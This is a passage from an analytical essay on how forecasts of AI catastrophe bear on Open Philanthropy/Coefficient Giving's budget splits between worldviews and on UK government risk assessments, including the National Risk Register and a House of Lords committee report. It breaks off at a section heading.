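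The tournament did visibly influence one grant programme. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks measuring whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser, can do difficult and consequential real-world work. It expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million over six months to two years.

Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests couldn't settle the disagreement about AI risk, and used the XPT as its example. The most concerned third of participants put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 7.5%, and the least concerned third put it at 0.01%. Yet both groups expected AI to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU by 2030, so the actual scores would favour neither side. Open Philanthropy contrasted this with the adversarial collaboration's question about METR's findings, where the concerned group put the chance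 of a yes at 28.3% and the sceptics put it at 1%. It took this as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

Open Philanthropy based the programme's design on that reasoning. It wanted tests on which a high score would make a sceptic more worried and a low score would reassure someone who expected catastrophe soon. It preferred tasks from real professions, with the hardest tasks taking an expert several hours, and a scale on which performance improves gradually, so that the results could serve as a warning. It was willing to accept tests that were expensive to run or needed human graders.

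It is unclear how much of this would have happened without the tournament. The call cites both forecasting projects in footnotes, alongside published criticism of benchmarks and the funder's many informal conversations with AI researchers. Open Philanthropy might well have launched the same programme on the basis of the criticism and conversations alone. The call's argument relies on a pattern across the XPT's questions, in which people agreed about test scores but disagreed about extinction. It does not use the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. A companion call for other research on the effects of language models, now on the website of Coefficient Giving, cites the XPT as a model for the kind of forecasting project it would fund.

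The money led to tests that governments used. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, a follow-up on capability evaluations, reports that the British and American AI safety institutes ran two of the resulting benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. Cybench covers cybersecurity, and LAB-Bench covers biological research. Claude already matched or beat human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories it was tested on, so that benchmark was becoming less useful as a warning.

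The programme also carried a risk, because a good test of what agents can do helps developers build better agents. Open Philanthropy considered this risk before the launch and judged that the benefits outweighed it. One critic later objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents, including about $1 million to Princeton University for a software-engineering benchmark.

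By 2025 Open Philanthropy was linking this work to "if-then commitments", in which an AI company agrees in advance to act, for example by pausing the training of more powerful models, if a system reaches a stated level of capability. These commitments also set thresholds, but for test results instead of probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can accept such a rule because they expect it to impose little burden, and someone who puts it at 7.5% can accept it because they expect it to take effect. They still have to agree on the test and on what a company should do when a system passes it.

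## Dividing a budget between worldviews

A funder with a fixed budget can spend more on AI safety only by spending less on something else, such as malaria nets or campaigns for farm animals. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how these causes compare. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can concern facts (how likely AI is to kill people), morality (how much unborn generations matter) or method (how far to trust a calculation built on guesses). Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, a policy Karnofsky called worldview diversification.

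### One worldview or several

Karnofsky first set out the argument against his own policy, using chickens as an example. At the time, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, which Karnofsky converted into roughly one year of hen life per cent. On these figures, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. On most views in between, one cause still does far more good per dollar than the other.

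If a funder could settle such questions, it would therefore probably find that one worldview is a far better guide than the rest. Even a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold advantage gives a worldview the highest expected value, and a philanthropist who backs it and turns out to be wrong doesn't go bankrupt. AI safety can have a large advantage of this kind if the funder counts future generations.

Karnofsky doubted that the real gaps were so large. He saw reasonable people reject each worldview after hearing the arguments for it, and he didn't fully trust his own way of modelling expected value. He tended to think that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. He also expected steeply diminishing returns, except from cash transfers to poor people. In causes such as AI risk, he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, and that ten times as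 much would do only about twice as much good.

He illustrated how these two beliefs work together:

1. A funder is choosing between ten worldviews. A given sum does one unit of good under each of nine of them and five units under the tenth.
2. If the funder puts all its money behind the tenth, it spends ten times that sum there and does twice the good, or 10 units.
3. If it spreads the money evenly, it does 5 + 9 = 14 units.

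This is still an expected-value argument, and it doesn't favour an even split. With the same diminishing returns throughout, the funder would do best by giving the leading worldview ten times as much as each of the others. The leader would get about 53% of the money, and the total would be 15.7 units. The argument also fails once the leader is more than nine times as good as the others, because backing it alone then beats the even split. Karnofsky accepted that an advantage of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

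Another of Karnofsky's arguments works even if nobody can compare the worldviews. People with different values who made rules before knowing which of them would be rich might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money must spend some of it on what the others care about. On his figures, this rule would roughly halve the good the rich person does by their own standards, but leave the others far better off than if they got nothing.

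Diversification also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in many causes can change direction when its best guess changes, and it can advise donors who don't share that guess. It also learns more about its own judgement. Karnofsky thought the AI work was more likely than not to have no impact, so a funder that backed only AI might never see a success and couldn't tell bad luck from bad decisions. He recommended diversification for large funders, but not for someone giving $100,000 a year or someone highly confident that one cause is best.

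### Separate buckets of money

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had no formula for dividing its money. It funded grants that looked strong by the standards of their own cause and seemed reasonably likely to compete with cash transfers. In a 2018 update, it proposed dividing its capital into buckets, each with its own criteria for grants. In a "long-termist" bucket, the criterion would be how much a grant improves civilisation's long-run prospects. The update also described two "near-termist" worldviews, one that counts only people and one that also gives substantial weight to animals. Under this plan, an AI safety grant would compete for money with pandemic prevention but not directly with bed nets.

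Open Philanthropy expected that a single measure for all grants would in practice hand nearly everything to one worldview. The choice of unit could even determine which worldview won. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person and that it counts for nothing:

- Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average. Helping chickens is so cheap that they would get most of the money.
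- Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is astronomical, so people would get the money.

Neither unit is obviously the right one. A funder faces the same difficulty when weighing the deaths of people now alive against the loss of future generations.

According to the update, a worldview would get a larger bucket if staff found it more credible, if much more was at stake should it be true, or if it offered unusually good opportunities by its own standards. Practical needs, such as keeping good scientific advisers, also counted. Staff would write down the splits they preferred and discuss their differences. The final decision belonged to the funders of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which supplied the money.

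Before completing any such process, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its capital for long-termist work and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also expected to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and another $50 million on scientific research. These judgements were provisional. It intended to change budgets gradually so that specialist staff could plan ahead.

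The update also described a deal in which a forecast would change the split. Long-termist buckets would get more money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse within a century rose above X%, and near-termist buckets would get more if it fell below Y%. AI is one of the main reasons someone might expect such a collapse. But Open Philanthropy didn't give values for X and Y, so nobody could use the deal to predict how a new AI forecast would affect the budget.

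### What a lower forecast would change

A forecast can affect both the size of a bucket and how a funder ranks the grants inside it. If every grant in a bucket aims to reduce the same AI risk, lowering the probability from 3% to 0.38% divides the value of each grant by about eight and leaves their order unchanged. The order changes when forecasters disagree about how or when a catastrophe would happen, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did. The overall probability matters more when a bucket also covers other dangers, because the same drop could put pandemics ahead of AI.

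The effect on a bucket's size depends on how the funder divides its money. Suppose it has $100 million for AI safety and global health. Counting only people now alive, a given sum does equal good in both causes at a 3% probability of extinction. This is close to the earlier case in which the AI programme removes 0.1% of the risk. Suppose also that Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns holds for both causes, so that ten times the money does twice the good. The good done is then proportional to the sum raised to the power 0.3.

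1. A funder maximising expected value moves money until the last dollar does equal good in both causes.
2. That happens when the AI budget divided by the health budget equals *r* to the power 1.43, where *r* is the good a given sum does in AI divided by the good it does in health.
3. At 3%, *r* is 1, so each cause gets $50 million.
4. At 0.38%, *r* falls to 0.127 and the ratio of the budgets to 0.052. AI gets about $5 million and health gets $95 million.

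A funder with a fixed, equal split would keep AI funding at $50 million. By the expected-value funder's measure, that would do about 12% less good than the best split. The loss is small for such a large misallocation because returns diminish steeply, so the extra money for health wouldn't have achieved much. If health grants had constant returns, like cash transfers, the expected-value funder would cut AI funding further, to about $2.6 million.

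Counting 100 trillion future lives as at stake raises *r* to about 1,600, even at 0.38%, and cuts global health's share of the $100 million to roughly $2,700.

| How the funder divides $100 million | AI budget at 3% | AI budget at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, people now alive | $50 million | $5 million |
| Expected value, 100 trillion future lives | Almost all | Almost all |
| Fixed equal buckets | $50 million | $50 million |

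The dispute between superforecasters and AI experts therefore matters greatly to a funder that maximises expected value for people now alive. It barely changes the budget split for a funder that also counts the vast number of people who may live in the future, and doesn't change it for one that gives each worldview a fixed share.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's early spending on AI was a modest part of its giving. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an entry on a reference site that uses a language model to check its claims, cites an outside analysis that put AI safety at $336 million of $2.8 billion since 2017, or about 12%. This may be consistent with the 2018 plan, because the plan's 50% covered all long-termist work and all the capital the funder would eventually give. But Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that, as of late 2025, global health had still received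 the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving.

The same site gives about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Figures for later years come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and building up the field, so they may not be comparable with the one for 2023:

| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
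|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Karnofsky had expected strongly diminishing returns beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. The field has grown so much since 2016 that his guess may no longer apply, but defending the present budget requires a newer estimate of the effect of additional spending.

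The funder had said publicly in October 2025 that the field needed more money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declined some promising grants, including some to conservative policy groups.
- Policy organisations gain credibility from having several funders, and from funders who suit their politics or region.
- One dominant funder has blind spots. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to act when better AI models made technical safety research more productive.
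- Total funding was small relative to the risk. Philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work.

The first three are reasons to want different donors, and they would apply even if Good Ventures had unlimited money. They also help explain the claim that outside donors could find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant. The climate comparison is weaker evidence of underfunding, because it doesn't show what another dollar would achieve in either field. The appeal cited a forecast by experts and superforecasters that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. It gave no probability that AI would cause a catastrophe of its own.

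A month later, the funder changed its name and turned its programmes into funds that any large donor could join. Berger (2025) had written in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders had planned, and the funder wanted to work with more donors.

 Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the funder would go on allocating money across multiple worldviews.

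Like the 2018 buckets, the funds use different standards. In global health, Coefficient Giving (2025) tries to convert different outcomes into common terms and compare grants directly. For catastrophic risks, it considers formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Staff therefore have no formula for adjusting their ranking of AI grants to a lower probability of AI extinction.

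Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which restates the policy, says the funder generally divides resources according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without using a single shared metric. The funder accepts that it will not maximise impact by any one standard. Under that rule, a lower forecast of AI catastrophe would shrink the AI budget only if it made the worldview behind AI safety less credible or made other catastrophic risks look more important.

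Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because the central database is gone and each fund now shows its own featured grants. Spending related to AI also crosses fund boundaries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call that offers $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. So forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can affect the global health budget too.

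### The reasons given for 2026

In March 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, described how he had changed his mind about AI. He wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that experts had recently been more accurate than superforecasters about the pace of AI. This is fairly direct evidence that forecasting records influenced a major funder's leadership, but those records concerned how fast AI would improve.

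Berger attributed the growth in technical safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, mainly to better opportunities. More capable models had made safety experiments easier, so the field was limited more by money and talent than by ideas. He warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff had little time and might do more good by helping to start new organisations.

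Within months the funder was on track to nearly triple its AI commitments. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* attributes this to shorter timelines, the many good opportunities staff were finding and a possible wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations need time to hire, so the funder wanted them to expand before that money arrived. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, who wrote the post, thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. On this account, the timeline mostly affected how fast the funder spent, and the funder did not use a probability of catastrophe to set the amount.

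Biosecurity commitments have risen at least fivefold since 2024, against about sixfold for AI, which also suggests that a changed view of AI explains only part of the growth. The funder says it is significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animals, and GiveWell reports a $175 million commitment for its recommendations in 2026, also an increase. More money seems to have made it easier to expand AI work without cutting other causes, although Berger's letter says that some zero-sum decisions between worldviews remain.

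Much of the expected new money would come from AI companies. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, estimates in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders would be worth $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February 2026 valuation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also argues that the next wave of safety funding depends on two stock-market listings. If that money arrives and goes mostly to AI safety, additional money there will do less good, and a funder trying to balance philanthropy as a whole might shift its own money elsewhere.

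### Other ways to divide the money

Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, alongside Moskovitz as a funder of AI-risk research. Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several recommenders to draw a curve for each applicant showing how the value of further money falls as the grant grows. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns assigning small sums to whichever applicant they value funding most at that point. Donors decide how much influence each recommender gets.

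This method diversifies across the recommenders' judgements without requiring them to agree on a probability of catastrophe. An applicant that one recommender strongly favours can get money even if the others see little in it. The fund also matches some donations from other donors, which gives those donors some influence over its spending. *ALTER Israel Semiannual Update End of 2025* (2025) describes an organisation seeking money from other donors so that it could receive the match.

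Other funds leave the split between worldviews to their donors. Someone who gives to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has already decided how much to spend on AI, so its managers only have to choose grants. EA Funds has separate funds for animals and for AI. Longview Philanthropy also runs funds and advises donors on AI safety, independently of Coefficient Giving.

When donors choose between funds, each fund's size depends partly on how well its staff raise money. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* attributes the Animal Welfare Fund's recent success mainly to a full-time leader and a strong team, and EA Funds hopes to repeat that success for AI. But good fundraising is not evidence that a cause deserves a larger share. Coefficient Giving will face this problem too as outside donors supply more of its funds' money.

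### Arbitrary sizes and missed trades

Critics of buckets can object that equal shares depend on how someone counts the worldviews. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update began with four combinations, since a person can be long-termist or near-termist and can count animals or not. It then merged the two long-termist ones because they recommend similar grants. If every bucket got an equal share, this merger would reduce long-termist work from half of the money to a third, even though no one's views had changed.

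A funder can avoid this by sizing each bucket according to its credence in the worldview, because merging two worldviews then adds their shares together. The credences are still personal judgements, and a funder could adjust them to justify the split it already wanted. But an expected-value calculation needs equally debatable judgements about the worth of future people and animals. Buckets at least prevent one bad judgement from redirecting the whole budget.

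Philosophers have proposed several rules for dividing resources between moral views that share no unit of value. The 2018 update mentions two of them, and bargaining theory supplies a third:

- **Variance normalisation** rescales each worldview's scores so that the available options vary equally under all of them. The funder then maximises the weighted total.
- **Minimax relative concession** looks at the share of its possible gains that each worldview gives up, and makes the largest such share as small as possible.
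- **Nash bargaining** maximises the product of the worldviews' gains. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a version in which a worldview's credence determines its bargaining power.

In the $100 million example, suppose we have equal credence in two worldviews that each value only their own cause. All three rules give each side $50 million, whether the AI forecast is 3% or 0.38%. The lower forecast divides every score of the AI worldview by about eight, but the rules ignore the scale of the scores. With Karnofsky's diminishing returns, each worldview achieves 81% of what it could with the whole budget. These rules make the split less arbitrary, but the AI forecast no longer affects it.

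Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built online tools for exploring such choices. Its Moral Parliament Tool lets users weight worldviews differently and see how the budget split changes under different voting and bargaining rules. Comparing several rules is useful to a funder because a split that changes little under most of them depends less on contested philosophy. Users still have to supply the weights and estimate what each project achieves.

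Fixed buckets can also leave both sides worse off than a trade would. Suppose the AI fund thinks a dollar this year does twice as much good as a dollar next year, while the health fund values the two equally. The AI fund could borrow $20 million from the health fund now and repay $30 million next year. The AI fund would value that repayment at only $15 million in this year's dollars, and the health fund would end up with $10 million more.

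The two sides can also make the split depend on the forecast. Suppose both think the risk is equally likely to turn out to be 10% or 0.38%. They agree to give the AI fund $60 million of the $100 million in the first case and $30 million in the second. The AI fund's average budget falls from $50 million to $45 million, but it has more money when the danger is greater. With constant returns, the deal raises the AI fund's expected good by about 18% and the health fund's by 10%. With Karnofsky's diminishing returns, the gains are about 5% and 2%.

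Worldviews that bargain before anyone knows the risk can agree to make the split depend on the forecast, whereas they would settle on equal shares if they bargained afterwards. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update suggested honouring the deals that worldviews would have made when they knew less. This gives a funder a principled reason to let an AI forecast change a worldview's share of the budget, but the funder has to guess what the worldviews would have expected and agreed to.

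Such deals are also hard to enforce. When the forecast arrives, one side has to give up money, and nobody outside the funder can force it to. Nobody can observe the true risk, so the deal has to specify which estimate to use. If the AI fund's own staff supply the estimate, they have a reason to estimate high, since that protects their budget. An outside panel would reduce this conflict of interest, but the budget could then depend on whether the panel is made up of superforecasters or AI experts.

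## Rating AI catastrophe in government risk assessments

Coefficient Giving avoids putting all its causes on one scale, but the British government routinely does this for emergencies. Its National Risk Register scores floods, terrorist attacks, pandemics, power cuts and dozens of other dangers for likelihood and for impact. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register is used for emergency planning and doesn't set budgets, but each danger in it has an official owner, a written scenario and people whose job is to prepare for it.

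### How the register scores a danger

The department responsible for a danger starts by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst version that officials consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely variations. For a pandemic, they assume that half the population falls ill. They then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for malicious acts. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats get the shorter period because they can change much more quickly.

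The previous edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), sets out the scales in more detail:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

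Officials score likelihood and impact separately, so a danger can get a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for impact, or the reverse. Deaths and cost are two of the indicators of impact. Officials score seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services and damage to the environment, and combine the scores into one number. They concentrate on harm to the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

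Officials estimate the likelihood of natural hazards and accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they consider what an enemy intends, what it can do and how vulnerable the target is. Outside experts then challenge the scores, and each score gets a confidence rating.

This method can include improbable dangers. The 2025 register gives a civil nuclear accident the lowest likelihood score and the highest impact score. Officials can still plan for one because many emergencies have similar consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, that call for the same stockpiles and response teams.

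### An AI catastrophe on the same scale

LEAP's forecasts from mid-2026 can be used to roughly score an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of one by the end of 2030 at 0.1%, and the median expert at 0.3%. That period is about four and a half years, close to the five years the register uses. The catastrophe would score 5 for impact, and its likelihood score would be 1 using the superforecasters' figure or 2 using the experts'.

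The two groups' disagreement amounts to one point on this scale. But three features of the method make the danger look smaller than it would in an expected-value calculation.

The top impact band has no upper limit. If an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of the UK's roughly 69 million people, 6.9 million would die, so a 0.1% chance of it amounts to 6,900 expected deaths. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people amounts to 200. Both get 5 for impact, but the accident gets 4 for likelihood and the AI catastrophe gets 1. Anyone who ranks dangers by their position on the chart would put the accident well ahead, although the AI catastrophe's expected death toll is about 35 times higher.

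The fixed period also leaves out most of the risk, since LEAP's superforecasters and experts place only about 4% to 6% of this century's risk before the end of 2030. A fixed period is reasonable for deciding how many hospital beds or generators to have ready, because a government can revise those plans later, but it is a poor guide to safety research that may take twenty years to produce anything useful.

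The instruction to discard highly unlikely variations may matter most. An official writing a scenario for an AI-assisted cyber attack would probably describe hospitals losing their records or a region losing electricity. Under this instruction, the official would leave out a version in which the attack contributes to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. AI catastrophe is an extreme version of several other risks, so it could be missing from the register without anyone having estimated its probability.

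It is also unclear which period should apply. Officials would use five years if they treated loss of control over an AI system as an accident, but two if they treated it as a malicious act. Over two years, the experts' 0.3% would shrink to about 0.13% if the risk were spread evenly over time, which would lower the likelihood score from 2 to 1. Analysts also have no obvious way to judge the intent of a system that nobody has yet built.

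Different experts would rate the risk very differently. Participants in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave most kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The estimate stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, and several other areas even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A 10% chance gets a likelihood score of 4, the same as a pandemic.

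The study's definition covered either a million deaths or losses of $100 billion, and the impact score would depend on which applied. If deaths were proportional to population, a million worldwide would include more than 8,000 in the UK, which scores 5. A $100 billion loss shared in proportion to national income would cost the UK a few billion pounds, which scores 4. An official could use published estimates to place "catastrophic AI risk" in the same cell as a pandemic or at the bottom of the likelihood scale, depending on whose threshold they chose.

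### Where AI stands in the 2026 register

The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 87 separate risks, and eight linked scenarios bring the total to 95. Defence Online (2026) reports that seven were new. The government's guide describes them:

- interference in democracy
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
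- disruption of data infrastructure
- a failure of digital resilience
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

None of these risks is a loss of control over AI. The guide treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by automating cyber attacks so that they are faster and need less skill.

The government classes AI itself, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register now covers "acute" risks, events with a beginning and an end that may call for an emergency response. It last included chronic risks in 2020. The 2023 edition still mentioned AI as an example of a chronic risk but contained no assessment of chronic risks, which Professional Security called a shame given how serious they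 are.

The assessment came later, in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks without likelihood scores. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science considered ordinary probability-based assessment less effective for such long-lasting, interconnected problems. Instead, they reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

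They have a point about many of these problems, since it makes little sense to ask for the probability of "AI" or "demographic change" when both are already happening. But a loss of control that kills a tenth of humanity would be an event, and forecasters have given it a probability and a date. By putting everything about AI into the chronic category, the government avoids the badly formed question about the general trend, but it also avoids asking how likely the catastrophe is, which is a well-formed question.

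The analysis includes advice for organisations that want to run similar workshops. They should avoid focusing on overly dystopian or utopian futures, and ask about the upside if a discussion becomes too dystopian. Participants should also not limit themselves to what seems likely. This is sensible for a company planning its workforce, but in a study of catastrophe, the advice about dystopian futures would steer people away from the outcomes that matter most.

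Chronic risks can still affect the register indirectly. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how AI and other chronic risks interact with that risk. This should capture AI's contribution to cyber attacks and pandemics, but no official in this process is obviously responsible for a catastrophe that starts with the AI system itself.

In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, neither promised this nor ruled it out. He said that all risks in the register were under review, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or impact score for them.

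AI isn't the only long-term danger that fits the register badly. When asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis replied in the Cabinet Office's *Climate Change* (2025) that the register focuses on acute risks "likely to occur over the next two-five years". Taken literally, that is wrong, since some of its entries have a less than 0.2% chance of occurring in that time. The reply shows how easily a rule about the period an estimate covers can be mistaken for a rule that the register lists whatever is likely.

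### The Lords committee's "remote chance"

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a more explicit judgement in *Large language models and generative AI*, which looked at what the technology might do over the following three years. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It used the risk register's impact scale, so "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It treated existential risk separately, as a global threat to human life.

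The argument about existential risk takes up seven paragraphs, numbered 149 to 155:

1. The committee described a scenario in which people gradually hand control to AI systems they don't understand, or in which a system pursues goals that conflict with human welfare. It called this scenario "highly disputed".
2. For a sense of scale, it cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event.
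3. It found that no existing system could pose such a risk and that experts didn't agree on the long-term likelihood. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were "a piece of the puzzle" but lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. He couldn't say with any certainty that solving this would take more than 20 years.
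4. It noted that some industry surveys gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others considered this unlikely.
5. It concluded that there was "a non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risk materialising. This was almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten.
6. It advised the government to monitor the possibility but not to let it distract from economic opportunities and "more limited immediate risks".

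The only numerical probability in this argument is the 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, which doesn't cover whether such a system would harm anyone. The committee cited no estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, although the XPT's medians had been public since 2023. The 2035 forecast was also on the cautious side. A few weeks before the report came out, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* had given a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

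The committee's figure can still lead to a low probability of catastrophe, after multiplying it by the chance that human-level AI would cause one if it arrived. Suppose that only human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that it has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. The total would be 1.5% using the Future Fund's 15% chance of catastrophe given arrival, 5% using the 50% from the most worried judge in Open Philanthropy's contest, and 0.1% using the 1% chance of extinction from the XPT's superforecasters. The committee doesn't show this step, so readers can't tell which of these estimates, if any, it had in mind.

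The terms it used are more precise than they look. British intelligence analysts use a standard vocabulary for probability, called the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. Each phrase stands for a range, and the 2025 risk register prints them:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% |
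| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The committee's three statements are inconsistent on this scale. If it is "almost certain" that existential risk will not materialise within three years, the chance that it will is at most 5%. But if it is only "highly likely" not to materialise within a decade, the chance is between 10% and 20%, which is above the 5% limit for a remote chance. To call the risk over the decade remote, the committee would have had to say its absence was "almost certain" for that period too.

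Read literally, the committee's estimate is far higher than those of the superforecasters or the experts. A 10–20% chance over ten years is roughly 5–11% over five, if the risk is spread evenly. On the register's scale, this would put existential risk from AI in the same cell as a pandemic, which the government ranks among the country's most serious risks.

The committee clearly didn't believe that, because it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary. The most likely explanation is that it chose "highly likely" to sound a little less certain about ten years than about three, without working out what this implied. The yardstick is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it works less well for statements that something will not happen, because readers have to subtract from 100% to see the risk.

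The committee's finding that catastrophic risk was "not likely" within three years has a similar problem. The nearest phrase on the yardstick is "unlikely", which means 25–35%. Nothing in the report suggests the committee thought there was a one-in-four chance of AI killing more than 1,000 people in Britain by 2027.

"Remote chance" is too broad to support the committee's advice, even if it was the right label. It covers the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, the XPT experts' 3%, and one in a million. For the UK's population, a 5% chance of extinction, the top of the range, means about 3.5 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 69. The risk register divides the same range into three scores because many of the dangers it covers fall there, but the Lords report doesn't indicate which of the three the committee meant.

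The last step, from a remote chance of catastrophe to a warning about distraction, also requires that attention to existential risk takes attention away from nearer risks, and that the nearer risks deserve it more. Several witnesses made the first claim, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The committee had itself warned that some organisations may have an interest in playing risks down or up. The committee did not estimate how much official time or money was going to either kind of risk.

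Its own recommendations suggest that the conflict is smaller than it feared, since someone worried about extinction would ask for much the same things. It asked the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

The committee had better grounds for its view of the near term. Very few forecasters expected an existential catastrophe within three years, and none has happened. But Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that no agreed warning indicators existed for catastrophic AI risk, and the committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". Its near certainty about the next three years is hard to reconcile with its belief that nobody would recognise the warning signs. It could reasonably have said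 that the risk was low but that it had only moderate confidence in that judgement, a distinction the register's confidence ratings exist to make.

### The government's response

The government did not dispute the committee's general view. In her covering letter, Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, agreed that large language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. Stowell (2024), who chaired the committee, replied that she was pleased the government shared the committee's assessment of "the stakes, trends and overarching approach".

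Of the committee's recommendations, the one with the clearest result was that the government publish an AI risk register, ideally aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment. The committee had complained that there was no publicly agreed framework for AI risks. When the House of Lords debated the report in November 2024, Stowell welcomed that the government had taken forward some of the committee's suggestions about a register. By February 2026, the technology department's register covered loss of control, although the Lords had advised ministers not to be distracted by that risk.

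The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) also records two speakers who held similar views of the odds but drew opposite conclusions. Stowell thought the committee's assessment had held up, and that the greatest danger was missing the opportunities AI offered. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent. But he thought the possibility of extinction called for regulating AI now, as is already done with dangerous technologies in medicine and defence. Neither gave a probability, and a more precise forecast might not have changed either speech, because they disagreed about whether a distant danger justifies early rules.

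### The number that Congress asked for

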